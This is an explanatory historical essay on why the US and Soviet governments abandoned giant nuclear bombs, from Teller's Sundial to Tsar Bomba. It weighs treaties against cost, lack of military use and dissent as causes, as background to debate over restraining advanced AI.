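# Why oversized weapons and megaprojects were abandoned, with or without a treaty, and what this predicts for AI

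## What does it mean to abandon a weapon or project without a treaty?

In July 1954 Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, told government advisers at a secret meeting that his laboratory was designing a 10,000-megaton bomb (Wellerstein, *An unearthly spectacle*, 2021). The most powerful weapon in the US arsenal today, the B83-1 bomb, yields at most 1.2 megatons (Kristensen, Korda et al., *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, 2026). The United States never built Teller's bomb, though no treaty has ever capped the size of a warhead.

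Since 1945, governments have designed and then given up many other very large projects, among them nuclear weapons in orbit, nuclear-powered bombers and an American supersonic airliner. Often both a treaty and a loss of interest played a part, though popular accounts tend to credit only one. How much each contributed matters because if states drop dangerous projects only when a treaty binds them, a dangerous new technology needs a treaty, but if they often do so for their own reasons, there are other ways to stop it. People now ask whether the most capable AI models need a treaty, and most of their evidence comes from these older cases.

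The size of a nuclear weapon is its yield, the energy of its explosion stated as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT, a megaton a million tons and a gigaton a billion. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba, yielded 50 megatons in October 1961, more than 3,300 times as much. Teller's 10-gigaton bomb would have had the yield of 200 Tsar Bombas, though damage grows more slowly than yield. The yield of one bomb is also a poor guide to that of a whole arsenal. The US gave up the giant bomb, but at its peak in 1960 its stockpile totaled about 20,000 megatons by Wellerstein's figures, equal to two of Teller's bombs, divided among thousands of smaller ones.

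### Where a project can stop

Restraint is a decision not to build, test or deploy something that the actor could have pursued. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), uses the word more narrowly, for a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. The wider sense also includes a moratorium, a declared temporary halt. In both senses the actor must have had a real option, which is hard to establish. Maas points out that when a state gives up a promising technology, people later tend to assume that it would never have worked and that the state knew this. Records sometimes show otherwise. In the late 1950s, American weapons scientists assured the Air Force that they could supply a 60-megaton bomb, weighing 25,000 pounds, without testing it.

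A project can be abandoned as an idea, during development, at the point of testing, or after deployment. In 1958 the US Air Force asked for a study of bombs of 100 to 1,000 megatons, but the following April its ruling council put off taking any position on them, so they remained an idea. Soviet engineers had a bomb of 20 to 30 megatons ready to test in the autumn of 1956, but officials postponed the test because nobody could predict the blast and fallout well enough, and in 1958 the government had the bomb taken apart. Tsar Bomba was tested successfully but never went into regular service. Deployed weapons can also be abandoned, though slowly. A US policy review ordered the retirement of the B83-1 in 2022, but Kristensen and colleagues judge that a small number were still in the stockpile in early 2026.

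A state may stop work at one of these points and continue it at the others. When the American pledge not to test nuclear weapons was about to expire, Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States would "continue its active program of weapon research, development and laboratory-type experimentation". After the 1963 test ban, American engineers kept two enormous empty bomb casings ready for about a decade, in case the ban collapsed and the government wanted to test a giant warhead at short notice. A claim that a state "abandoned" a weapon is therefore unclear unless it specifies which activity ended.

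### Six causes

Six causes account for most of the decisions to stop.

- *Lack of use*: the project does no job that something cheaper or better does not already do. Redundancy is one of the reasons that Kristensen and colleagues give for the B83-1's retirement, along with its age and high yield.
- *Cost*: the project would take more money, material or skilled labour than its backers will spend. In 2022 the US Air Force dropped plans for an uncrewed companion to its new B-21 bomber as "not turning out to be cost effective".
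- *Dissent*: people inside the project, or officially advising the government or company that runs it, object. In 1957 Thomas Murray, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked President Eisenhower whether a proposed 60-megaton bomb was necessary, and whether it was consistent with moral law.
- *Public opposition*: citizens, campaign groups, the press or voters outside the project press for a halt. In the 1950s alarm about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests helped to push governments into talks on banning them, a history set out in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.
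- *Tacit restraint*: each rival holds back on condition that the other does, with no signed text. In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for a year "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union", an offer he repeated that November in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958).
- *Formal agreement*: states or companies make a treaty or other written commitment. The 1963 test ban left only underground tests, and no hole in the ground could contain the fireball of a 50-megaton bomb, which is about three miles in radius.

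Public opposition does not require a majority. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that a Gallup poll in July 1961, after years of protest about fallout, found that Americans favoured testing by two to one.

Few projects stopped for one of these reasons alone. The 60-megaton bomb that troubled Murray, for example, was the top priority of the general in charge of the American bomber force. Murray's appeal led Eisenhower to order a study, which concluded that the bomb was probably "not appropriate", seemingly in large part because it would bring bad publicity at home and abroad. The study rejected Murray's own argument, finding that big bombs raised no moral question that other weapons of mass destruction did not. The bomber force kept pressing for the weapon and expected a test in 1958. Then Eisenhower limited that year's test series to 15 megatons in total, which ruled the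 test out, and the moratorium that began a few months later was a further obstacle.

Such mixtures arise partly because many offices have a say, each with its own worries. The causes also affect one another. A treaty is easier to get when a weapon has little use, because a government gives up little by signing away a weapon it hardly wants. Once the treaty is in force, returning to the weapon is harder because the government would have to break or leave the treaty.

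### The agreements

Five Cold War agreements recur in these cases. The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 had no signed text. The United States and Britain stopped all nuclear tests at the end of October 1958, as talks opened in Geneva, and the Soviet Union stopped a few days later. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium with a broadcast on 30 August 1961, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes. The same three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, and it took effect on 10 October. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground if no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and took effect on 10 October that year. It banned states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit,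 on the Moon or elsewhere in space; the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* gives the full text. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only small, fixed, ground-based defences against long-range missiles and banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile ones. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. SALT II, which the same two countries signed on 18 June 1979, capped their long-range missiles and bombers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, it also banned systems for placing nuclear weapons in orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles", which enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. The United States never ratified SALT II, but both sides undertook to respect it until President Reagan announced in 1986 that American forces would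 no longer follow its limits, as the Federation of American Scientists records.

What a treaty forbids depends largely on its verbs. The Limited Test Ban Treaty restricts explosions, so a state could design and build a gigantic bomb and keep it in a bunker without violating the treaty. The Outer Space Treaty restricts where weapons go. A state may develop an orbital bomb on the ground, and, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes, nuclear-armed missiles may still pass through space on the way to their targets. SALT II also covered earlier stages of work. In the text published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the parties promise "not to develop, test, or deploy" certain systems. The ABM Treaty uses the same three verbs, and in the 1980s American lawyers argued at length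 about how much laboratory work "develop" covered.

### Four tests for telling the causes apart

If a government dropped a project before anyone had begun to negotiate a treaty, the treaty did not cause the decision. The start of talks matters more than the signature, because the prospect of a treaty can hold officials back. In May 1963, eleven weeks before the signing of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the head of the US disarmament agency warned the Atomic Energy Commission that its studies of very large bombs would damage the American negotiating position if they became public. Even when a decision came after a treaty, the treaty may not have caused it, since the government may already have lost interest.

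Internal papers and public statements can give very different reasons for abandoning a weapon. In March 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, set a formal requirement for a "very high-yield" bomb that a B-52 could drop. A few months later, defending the test ban before Congress, he testified that the United States had "no great interest" in such weapons. Someone who read only the testimony would conclude that the United States gave them up because it had little use for them. Internal papers are slanted too, because officials write them to win arguments and budgets. Many are also still secret. When Wellerstein obtained some of the laboratory reports on the 1,000-megaton device that was to set off Teller's bomb, censors had blacked out nearly every word except the dates and numbers.

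The test for tacit restraint is whether a country's choice depended on what its rival did, and the nuclear test moratorium mostly passes. The Soviet Union announced in August 1961 that it would test again, then set off 31 explosions in three months. The United States resumed underground tests that September and atmospheric tests the following April. But US restraint did not depend entirely on Soviet restraint. When the Soviet Union kept testing in the first days of November 1958, Eisenhower declared the United States free of its offer but still did not resume testing. A rival's move can also prompt a decision that many people at home already wanted. Burr and Montford (2003) trace the end of the moratorium to pressure for new tests on both sides.

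*Did interest return when circumstances changed?* The reason a project revives suggests why it had stopped. A weapon revived by a new kind of target was probably dropped for lack of a use, and one revived by a bigger budget was probably dropped because of its cost. The Soviet announcements of 1961 revived American interest in giant bombs within weeks, although no new target had appeared, and one group of weapons scientists wanted yields of up to 1,000 megatons reconsidered. A scientist at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the bombs' non-nuclear parts, said in early 1962 that the military would like a few in the stockpile "even though no known targets justify such weapons". Lack of a use had been a real obstacle, but a weak one once the Soviet Union had such a bomb. This test is less helpful where interest never returned, because circumstances may not have changed enough to revive it.

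An invented case shows how the tests work together. A country called Arden begins work on a giant torpedo for wrecking harbours. In the third year its rival, Brask, test-fires one of its own. In the fourth year Arden's defence ministry cancels the project. Talks on banning such weapons open in the fifth year, the two countries sign a treaty in the sixth, and Arden's president tells the press that the country gave up its torpedo for the sake of peace.

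The treaty cannot have caused the cancellation, because Arden's ministry acted a year before the talks. In a memo from the fourth year, released decades later, the ministry reasoned that four ordinary torpedoes would do the same damage as the giant one for a third of the money. The memo does not mention peace. This suggests that Arden cancelled the giant torpedo because it had little use and cost too much. Brask had just gone ahead when Arden stopped, so this was not tacit restraint. In the twelfth year, Brask installed harbour barriers that ordinary torpedoes could not break. Arden's admirals asked for the giant torpedo back, and the ministry refused because the treaty forbade it.

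Cost and lack of use stopped the torpedo, and a formal agreement kept it stopped. An observer in the tenth year would have called the treaty an empty gesture, and up to then it had made no difference. If Brask had never tested, and the memo had read "hold for as long as Brask holds", the cancellation in the fourth year would have been tacit restraint, and a single Brask test before the treaty could have ended it.

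## Why did a bigger bomb stop being a better weapon?

In the early 1950s, a large yield made up for bad aim. Two early American hydrogen bombs, the Mark 17 and Mark 24, could destroy a target even after missing it by miles, according to The National Interest's *How the Cold War Arms Race Meant Bigger and Bigger Bombs*. By 1970, the newest American missiles carried warheads of well under a megaton.

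### How damage grows with yield

Blast spreads in every direction, so its energy fills a volume that grows with the cube of the distance. *Science and society test VIII* (Hafemeister, 1983) shows that close to the explosion, the pressure is therefore roughly proportional to the yield divided by the distance cubed. A bomb needs eight times the yield to produce the same pressure twice as far away. The radius of destruction thus grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area, which depends on the square of the radius, grows with the yield to the power two thirds. Ten times the yield gives about 2.15 times the radius and 4.6 times the area.

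People often confuse the radius of a bomb's damage with the area. Wellerstein writes that raising a bomb's yield from 10 megatons to 100 slightly more than doubles the damage. That is true of the radius, which by his figures grows from 9.4 miles to 20.3 for medium damage, but the area grows from about 280 square miles to about 1,300. When a reader pointed this out in the comments on a companion post, *The possibility of bigger bangs*, Wellerstein (2021) replied that distance mattered more to the people who chose targets, because it determined how far a bomb could miss and still work. By either measure, ten times the energy does much less than ten times the damage.

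The area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its yield. Analysts account for this with equivalent megatonnage, which they calculate by raising each bomb's yield in megatons to the power two thirds and adding up the results. One 100-megaton bomb comes to about 21.5, ten 10-megaton bombs to about 46, and a hundred 1-megaton bombs to 100, though the total yield is the same each time. In general, splitting the same yield among *n* equal bombs multiplies the destroyed area by the cube root of *n*. According to Atomic Archive's *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon*, a 1-megaton bomb destroys 80 square miles, while eight 125-kiloton bombs, with the same total yield, destroy 160.

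Equivalent megatonnage assumes that the circles of damage do not overlap and that every square mile is worth destroying. The second assumption overstates the value of very large bombs. One megaton can destroy most cities and many of their suburbs, so much of the extra area under a 100-megaton explosion would be countryside. The formula gives Teller's 10,000-megaton bomb an equivalent megatonnage of about 460, but the usual scaling laws would no longer hold for an explosion that large, because it would in effect blow a hole in the atmosphere.

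### What a bomber could lift

As a rule of thumb, bigger bombs destroy less area for their weight. Wellerstein says a nuclear weapon's weight is roughly proportional to its yield, so a 100-megaton bomb weighs about ten times as much as a 10-megaton one but destroys only 4.6 times the area.

The rule is approximate, and some estimates from the time don't fit it. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Kennedy that a 50-megaton bomb would weigh 20,000 to 25,000 pounds and a 100-megaton bomb about 30,000. By those figures, doubling the yield would have added 20 to 50 percent to the weight and almost 60 percent to the area destroyed, so the larger bomb would have destroyed more area per pound. By 1962 American designers thought they might fit 50 megatons into 10,000 pounds, so more research might have reduced the weight per megaton.

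The limit on what one aircraft could carry was harder to get around. In 1963 Seaborg described a 50-megaton bomb, based on an existing design, that would weigh 35,000 pounds and be about the largest object that could fit in a B-52's bomb bay. The same aircraft could carry two Mark 41s, the most powerful bombs the United States ever deployed, at about 25 megatons each. Together they would destroy about a quarter more area than the single larger bomb, and they could hit two different places. The Soviet Union had to hang the roughly 60,000-pound Tsar Bomba underneath a specially modified bomber.

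Missiles could lift much less than bombers. The Minuteman, the main American land-based missile from the 1960s on, had a small payload because solid-fuel engines of its size were at the limit of the technology in 1956. Requirements issued in August 1958 then fixed the missile's dimensions and payload for years.

### Accuracy in place of yield

Aim matters most against hard targets such as missile silos, which engineers build to withstand blast. They measure hardness as the pressure that a structure can survive, in pounds per square inch (psi). The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle within which half of the warheads land. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, defines the lethality of a warhead against hard targets as

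$$K = \frac{Y^{2/3}}{\mathrm{CEP}^2}$$

where *Y* is the yield in megatons. Halving the miss distance makes *K* four times as large. To get the same gain from yield alone, a designer would need a warhead eight times as powerful, because eight to the power two thirds is four. (Leitenberg writes that halving the miss raises lethality eightfold, but by his own formula the increase is fourfold.)

His figures for silos show how large the advantage is. A 95 percent chance of destroying a silo requires a *K* of 39 if the silo can withstand 300 psi, and 150 if it can withstand 2,000 psi. If an enemy hardens its silos from 300 to 2,000 psi, an attacker can keep the same chance of destroying them by making its warheads about seven and a half times as powerful or by halving the distance by which they miss.

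Engineers cut the miss distance by far more than half. According to Hafemeister, the typical miss of an American missile shrank from about five miles in 1954 to a quarter of a mile in 1970. His formula for blast pressure implies that destroying a 300-psi silo would take well over 1,000 megatons from five miles away, but only about 200 kilotons from a quarter of a mile. A missile with 1970 accuracy could therefore destroy a silo with less than a hundredth of the yield of Tsar Bomba, which would itself usually have failed with 1954 accuracy.

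A twentyfold gain in accuracy could in principle have allowed yields to fall by a factor of 8,000 (20 cubed). But American yields fell only about a hundredfold over the period, from 9 megatons on the Titan missile to between 50 and 335 kilotons on the Polaris, Poseidon and Minuteman. Hafemeister infers that designers kept the extra yield to destroy hardened silos and make success more likely.

Even very accurate weapons gain from some yield. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, compare the most powerful American conventional bombs, equal to 3 to 5 tons of TNT, with the weakest American nuclear weapon, at roughly 300 tons. They argue that a conventional bomb must hit a hardened target directly, while a nuclear weapon need only land close, so it can still work when jamming, bad weather or a target that has moved causes a miss. Their argument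 supports keeping some nuclear yield as a margin for error, but far less than a megaton.

### Several warheads on one missile

Once a small warhead could destroy targets that had required a large one, a missile could carry several. The United States deployed its first multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) on the Minuteman III in 1970. These warheads travel on one missile and then separate towards different targets.

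Several small warheads destroy more area than one large warhead of the same total yield, and Atomic Archive lists this as one reason for MIRVs. But MIRVs also reduced the total yield a missile could carry. By Leitenberg's estimate, the equipment for carrying and releasing the warheads, together with decoys and other aids for getting past defences, could take up a third to a half of the weight that a missile delivered. If it takes half and yield falls in proportion, a missile needs more than four warheads to destroy more area than a single large one would. The Minuteman III carried three. On the same assumption about yield, it destroyed about a tenth more area than a single large warhead would have if the equipment took a third of the weight, and about a tenth less if it took half.

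The stronger reasons were the number of targets and the prospect of missile defences, which Ruchonnet (1976) names as the main ones in *MIRV*, a once-secret history from Teller's laboratory at Livermore. Early American missiles were aimed mostly at cities and industry, but the list of military targets kept growing, while McNamara's insistence on cost-effectiveness held down the number of missiles. Covering the list therefore required more warheads per missile. Soviet work on missile defence, which the United States confirmed in 1960, was another reason to add warheads, because several arriving together could overwhelm interceptors that might stop one. Ruchonnet adds that an arsenal of only large bombs wastes nuclear material, which smaller warheads can spread over more targets.

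Ruchonnet was writing for a weapons laboratory, so his conclusion that MIRVs were "fully justifiable" is unsurprising, but he also records the objections. An influential group in the Air Force preferred large yields and was reluctant to divide the payload, while other critics wanted to build more missiles instead. Ruchonnet grants that they had a point. When MIRVs were first proposed in the early 1960s, planners did not know exactly where some targets were or how hardened they were, and a large yield helps compensate for both uncertainties. The objections weakened as the information improved and the cap on missile numbers stayed in place. MIRVs still had a drawback that better aim could not remove, because putting the same number of warheads on fewer missiles left an enemy with fewer silos to hit.

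### Where size still helped

Heat is the largest omission from equivalent megatonnage. A nuclear explosion gives off much of its energy as light and heat, which thin out with the square of the distance instead of the cube. In perfectly clear air, the area a bomb sets on fire would grow in direct proportion to its yield, so splitting that yield among smaller bombs would not burn a larger area. Haze and cloud absorb some of the heat, so the burned area grows more slowly in practice, but Wellerstein agrees that heat "scales much better than blast damage". A 1963 study he cites estimated that a 10,000-megaton weapon exploding 28 miles up could start fires across an area 500 miles wide, about the size of France. The poor scaling of blast would not be enough reason to reject such a bomb if the aim was to burn a region and the bomb could be delivered.

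Deep bunkers were another exception. Better aim can put a warhead on the ground directly above a bunker, but only more energy will get through hundreds of feet of rock. The American bomber force wanted its 60-megaton bomb partly to break open command posts inside mountains. In 1963 McNamara told Congress that very high yields were of no great interest, but a year later the Defense Department secretly told President Johnson that they were "significantly superior" against such targets.

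The Soviet Union also kept very large warheads on its missiles for longer than the United States did. It tested devices of 19 to 24 megatons in 1962, and The National Interest connects the largest with the warhead of the Soviet R-36 missile, which could threaten a deeply buried target or a whole metropolitan area. Lower missile accuracy would have made large warheads more attractive. Leitenberg reports that, until the 1980s, estimates consistently rated American weapons as much more capable of destroying hard targets.

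Fallout grows with size too, though for most purposes this counted against the giant bomb. The amount depends on how much of the yield comes from splitting atoms, so for a given type of bomb it rises in direct proportion to yield. At its full 100 megatons, Tsar Bomba would have released about half as much radioactive debris as all the nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium combined. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who led its design, had calculated in 1958 that even a "clean" bomb would cause about 6,600 early deaths per megaton worldwide over the following 8,000 years. Twenty-two bombs of 1 megaton could destroy the same area by blast while causing, by Sakharov's estimate, about a fifth as many of these deaths. Lethal fallout might also spread beyond the enemy's borders, which was one reason US Air Force staff thought a 1,000-megaton weapon "feasible but not desirable".

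### Smaller bombs in a larger arsenal

The change shows up in the average yield of US warheads, which is the stockpile's total megatonnage divided by the number of warheads. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the megatonnage for each year and the warhead counts up to 1961. The NNSA, which maintains the warheads, gives the counts for later years.

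| Year | Warheads | Total megatons | Average yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339 | 0.20 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 3.17 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1.10 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 | 0.49 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 12,786 | 0.41 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 5,619 | 0.23 |
| 1993 | 11,511 | 2,647 | 0.23 |

The average is a rough guide, because it mixes bombs meant for cities and silos with thousands of small battlefield weapons. Much of the fall between 1957 and 1960 came from adding small weapons, since total megatonnage was still rising. The average fell in 1961 because the United States scrapped or converted many of its largest bombs, in the same year that the Soviet Union set off Tsar Bomba. The United States retired 1,571 weapons that year, and its total yield fell by more than 9,500 megatons even though it built 5,162 new ones. The retired weapons must therefore have averaged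 at least six megatons each. No treaty required the United States to retire them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty was two years away, and it put no limit on stockpiles.

Total US megatonnage peaked at about 20,000 in 1960, then fell and recovered to nearly 17,000 in 1964 before its long decline. The largest yields fell as well, from the 25 megatons of the Mark 41 to the 1.2 megatons of the B83-1. But the United States kept adding warheads until 1967 even as it gave up the giant bomb. Between 1960 and 1967, total megatonnage fell by 38 percent, but the area that the arsenal could destroy by blast fell by only about 13 percent, assuming that every weapon had the average yield for its year.

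## Who stopped the 100-megaton and gigaton bombs, and did the test ban matter?

Before anyone had built a hydrogen bomb, weapons scientists could work out that very high yields would bring a poor return. Some of them proposed giant bombs anyway, and between 1954 and 1963 officials in Washington and Moscow had to decide several times whether to go ahead.

### Gnomon, Sundial and RDS-202

In July 1954 Teller proposed a 1,000-megaton device, Gnomon, that would set off a 10,000-megaton device, Sundial. Hydrogen bombs work in stages. A first explosion compresses and ignites a second capsule of fuel, which can do the same to a third, so a designer who does not care about weight can in principle keep adding stages. In 1949 Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, two physicists on the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, had argued against building hydrogen bombs at all, partly because there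 was "no inherent limit in the destructive power that may be attained with them".

By 1954 Rabi chaired the committee. That spring, the only design Teller's laboratory tested in the Pacific had failed, and the Commission had cancelled another that relied on the same principle. Wellerstein (2012), in *In Search of a Bigger Boom*, suggests that Teller was trying to raise the stakes, and quotes from the committee's minutes. James Fisk was ready to endorse Livermore's work on small weapons but wondered how much of the laboratory's effort the giant bomb was taking up. Walter Whitman was shocked and said the bomb would contaminate the earth. Rabi thought the proposal was an advertising stunt. Norris Bradbury, the director of the older weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, told the committee at the same series of meetings that the highest-yield weapons needed no more work. He saw little reason to go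 above 3 megatons if the country could routinely make warheads of that size that were easy to deliver.

The committee could only advise, and Livermore carried on. By March 1955 its staff had written at least 40 reports on Gnomon, and they planned to test a prototype in the Pacific in 1956. A December 1955 memo on the "Tsunami Problem" mentions a projected 60-megaton explosion, four times the size of the largest that the United States ever set off. The test never took place. The memo's title suggests that planners were worried about waves, but Wellerstein does not establish who called off the test or why. A scientist who had worked with Teller told Wellerstein that Teller was serious about Sundial, the 10,000-megaton bomb, "until the next enthusiasm took over". Teller's loss of interest may be the main reason Sundial was abandoned.

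The Soviet Union gave up a giant test of its own in the same year. In late 1955 Avraamiy Zavenyagin, a KGB general and a minister in charge of the nuclear programme, proposed adding much more fuel to the country's new two-stage hydrogen bomb. The result was RDS-202, a bomb of 20 to 30 megatons. Officials held it back in the autumn of 1956 because nobody could predict its effects well enough. It weighed 24 to 26 tons, and Soviet machine shops could barely make it. Workers had to weld the front of the casing together from 1,520 pieces.

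Zavenyagin died on the last day of 1956, and the project seems to have ended with his death. The government put the bomb into storage the following March. In February 1958 Soviet designers tested a much more efficient type of warhead, which left little reason to keep an enlarged version of the old one. The government dismantled the bomb that year and recycled its materials, leaving only the casing.

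Both of these tests were dropped two years before the testing moratorium. The main obstacle to the Soviet test was the danger of detonating the bomb, which was much greater than with smaller weapons. The test was first postponed, then cancelled because it lost a powerful backer.

### Sixty megatons for the bomber force

Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, had a more definite purpose for its 60-megaton bomb than Teller had for Sundial. It wanted to destroy cities and break open bunkers inside mountains, like the one the United States was then building for its own government at Raven Rock. The force's commander, General Thomas Power, supported the bomb, and laboratories were eager to supply it.

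Murray's moral argument had failed, since the officials who advised Eisenhower against the bomb did so mostly because of the publicity. But Murray had put a weapon that the military wanted in front of the president, and it stayed a presidential matter. Seaborg later maintained that an implicit policy had grown up under Eisenhower that the Commission and its laboratories would not pursue such high yields on their own authority. (Seaborg said this in 1963, when he seems to have been in no hurry to build a giant bomb, so the policy may have been firmer in his telling than it was in the 1950s.)

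Eisenhower then capped the 1958 tests at 15 megatons, which ruled out testing the bomb but did not forbid the bomb. Livermore offered to supply it untested, or to supply a lighter 45-megaton bomb, but the Air Force never got either. The lack of a test does not fully explain this, because the United States built about 500 of the 25-megaton Mark 41 and deployed it without ever testing it at full strength. Officials had already concluded that the larger bomb was inappropriate, and no president overruled them.

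The Air Force was meanwhile studying weapons of up to 1,000 megatons, at the request its chief of staff had made a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Its planners worried about stray fallout and doubted that testing such a weapon was practical. When the Air Force Council put off taking a position in April 1959, the moratorium was five months old and diplomats were negotiating a test ban in Geneva. That may have made it easier to postpone the question, but both of the recorded reasons concern the weapon itself and would have applied without any talks.

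### The Tsar Bomba

On 10 July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, summoned his nuclear scientists to the Kremlin and told them that testing would resume in the autumn. The confrontation over Berlin was nearing its peak. Khrushchev thought the new American president was weak, and the Soviet Union had deployed hardly any long-range missiles that could threaten the United States directly. In his memoirs he attributed the decision to pressure from scientists and the military, but people around him thought he felt he had to look tough.

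Sakharov told Khrushchev that more tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev was furious, and answered that he would be "a jellyfish and not Chairman of the Council of Ministers" if he listened to such people. In the same meeting somebody, possibly the designer Yuri Trutnev, proposed a 100-megaton bomb. Khrushchev seized on the idea, saying it should hang over the capitalists like the sword of Damocles.

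Sakharov then ran the project. According to his memoirs, he had been thinking about a record-breaking bomb well before anyone formally asked for one, and he hoped that a big enough explosion would allow this to be the last series of atmospheric tests. He had objected at the Kremlin to testing in general, and after losing that argument he saw a single enormous test as a possible way to end testing. The accounts of his objection and his hope both come from recollections, and because he later regretted much of his weapons work, he had a motive to remember the hope clearly.

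The team had four months. They found the leftover casing of RDS-202 and decided to reuse it with the more efficient design of 1958, which would give well over twice the yield RDS-202 would have had, at about the same weight. Late in the work, Sakharov's colleague Evsei Rabinowich concluded that the bomb would not work. Sakharov disagreed but lacked the mathematics to prove it, so he changed the design a few days before the test.

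Sakharov's most important change was to replace the uranium with lead. In most hydrogen bombs, at least half of the energy comes from a final stage of fission, when fast neutrons from the fusion reactions split atoms of uranium-238. Lead does not split, so the change cut the yield from 100 megatons to 50 and reduced fission's share of the energy to about 3 percent. The bomb released a little under two megatons' worth of fission products, while the full version would have released around 50. It was one of the cleanest bombs ever tested, relative to its size. By Sakharov's reckoning, the radioactive carbon it created would still cause about 330,000 early deaths over the following 8,000 years.

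Khrushchev announced the test in a speech on 17 October. He gave his party congress another reason for halving the yield, saying the full bomb might break Soviet windows. The United Nations appealed to him not to go ahead. On 30 October a bomber dropped the weapon over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where it exploded about 13,000 feet up and produced a fireball nearly six miles across. The blast wave reflected off the ground and pushed the fireball upwards, so almost all the fallout went into the stratosphere.

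Soviet reasons for not deploying the 100-megaton version are harder to document than the American ones. According to Wellerstein, both countries looked into a 100-megaton warhead for long-range missiles, and neither went forward. The obvious explanation is that the Soviet bomb had been for show and one explosion was enough, and that a slow bomber carrying it underneath would have been a poor way to attack the United States. Sakharov had hoped the test series would be the last, but high-yield Soviet explosions went on for another year, and he blamed them for his final break with the weapons establishment.

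### Scorn in public, estimates in private

The White House called the planned test "atomic blackmail" and "terrorism". After the explosion, it added that the government had considered such weapons several years earlier and found that they "would not provide an essential military capability". That was a fair summary of what Eisenhower's officials had concluded, but the Kennedy administration was looking at such weapons again. Soon after Khrushchev first mentioned 100 megatons, General Austin Betts, who dealt with weapons at the Atomic Energy Commission, asked both laboratories what it would take to match him, and they sent rough figures within a week.

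Scientists and the Commission told the government at least four times in five years that it could have a giant bomb, counting Livermore's offer to the bomber force.

| Date | Bomb on offer | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 60 megatons at 25,000 pounds, or 45 megatons at 22,000 | No test needed |
| October 1961 | 100 megatons at about 30,000 pounds | Ready in six months to a year at the highest priority; a test at no more than 10 megatons |
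| December 1962 | 100 megatons at 30,000 pounds (Los Alamos), or an enlarged Mark 41 at 20,000 (Livermore) | Three years for the Los Alamos bomb and one for Livermore's; devices ready to test by the end of 1963 |
| April 1963 | 50 megatons, perhaps 65, at 35,000 pounds | No test needed; first bomb in 1966 |

The offers became less attractive as the government came closer to accepting one. In December 1962 Livermore thought it could enlarge the Mark 41 within a year and keep it to 20,000 pounds. Four months later, with a formal request pending, the estimate was 35,000 pounds and about three years. In 1962 Livermore had also tested a lighter design called RIPPLE, which is still largely secret. It promised a great deal of fusion energy for its weight, but its shape would have been awkward for a bomb bay. The lightest designs were, in Seaborg's words, "yet to be proven feasible".

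Seaborg never refused to build the bomb, but in 1961 he told Kennedy that a crash effort would interfere with other programmes. In December 1962 he warned McNamara that building it would take "a scope of effort much larger than any previous AEC weaponization effort", and said he would not start without explicit direction from the president.

McNamara's requirement of March 1963 was therefore one that the Commission had already said it could meet, though at a price. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told Seaborg that the Pentagon wanted the largest yield that a B-52 could carry "without requiring further nuclear tests". Because of that condition, a test ban alone would not have stopped the bomb. Seaborg replied in April by offering the enlarged Mark 41 and again insisted that the president would have to decide.

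By 1963, the administration's scorn for the Soviet bomb, voiced for propaganda in 1961, had become a modest restraint on its own policy. That May, William Foster, the head of the disarmament agency, warned Seaborg about the studies becoming public and pointed to what presidents had said about the purposes of American nuclear forces. A government that had called the Soviet bomb terrorism would look ridiculous, or worse, if newspapers found it designing a similar one. Around the same time, somebody forbade the Commission to develop weapons whose casings would not fit inside existing aircraft. Wellerstein thinks this was probably because people would see such an object and start to speculate.

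### Did the treaty stop the American bomb?

There is a good case that the test ban mattered. The Commission advised the White House and Congress that underground testing would let it keep improving nearly every part of the arsenal except the very high yields, so the country had to choose between superbombs and the treaty. When the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect in October 1963, the Pentagon's requirement for a superbomb was seven months old, the laboratories had a design, and engineers were working on the casing. If Kennedy had given the order when Seaborg described the options in December 1962, devices could have been ready to test by the end of 1963. Kennedy signed the treaty after hearing all this, and after General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, had told him bluntly that he wanted a 100-megaton bomb.

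The ban was also a serious technical obstacle to a 100-megaton bomb. Seaborg had said in 1961 that such a weapon would need a test, even if only at reduced yield, to make sure it was reliable. The new designs that would have made it easier to carry needed testing most.

However, the United States never ordered a 50-megaton bomb, even though the treaty left it free to build one. LeMay himself accepted the Commission's assurance that it could develop the bomb without testing. If the ban had been the only obstacle, the first one should have come off the production line in about 1966.

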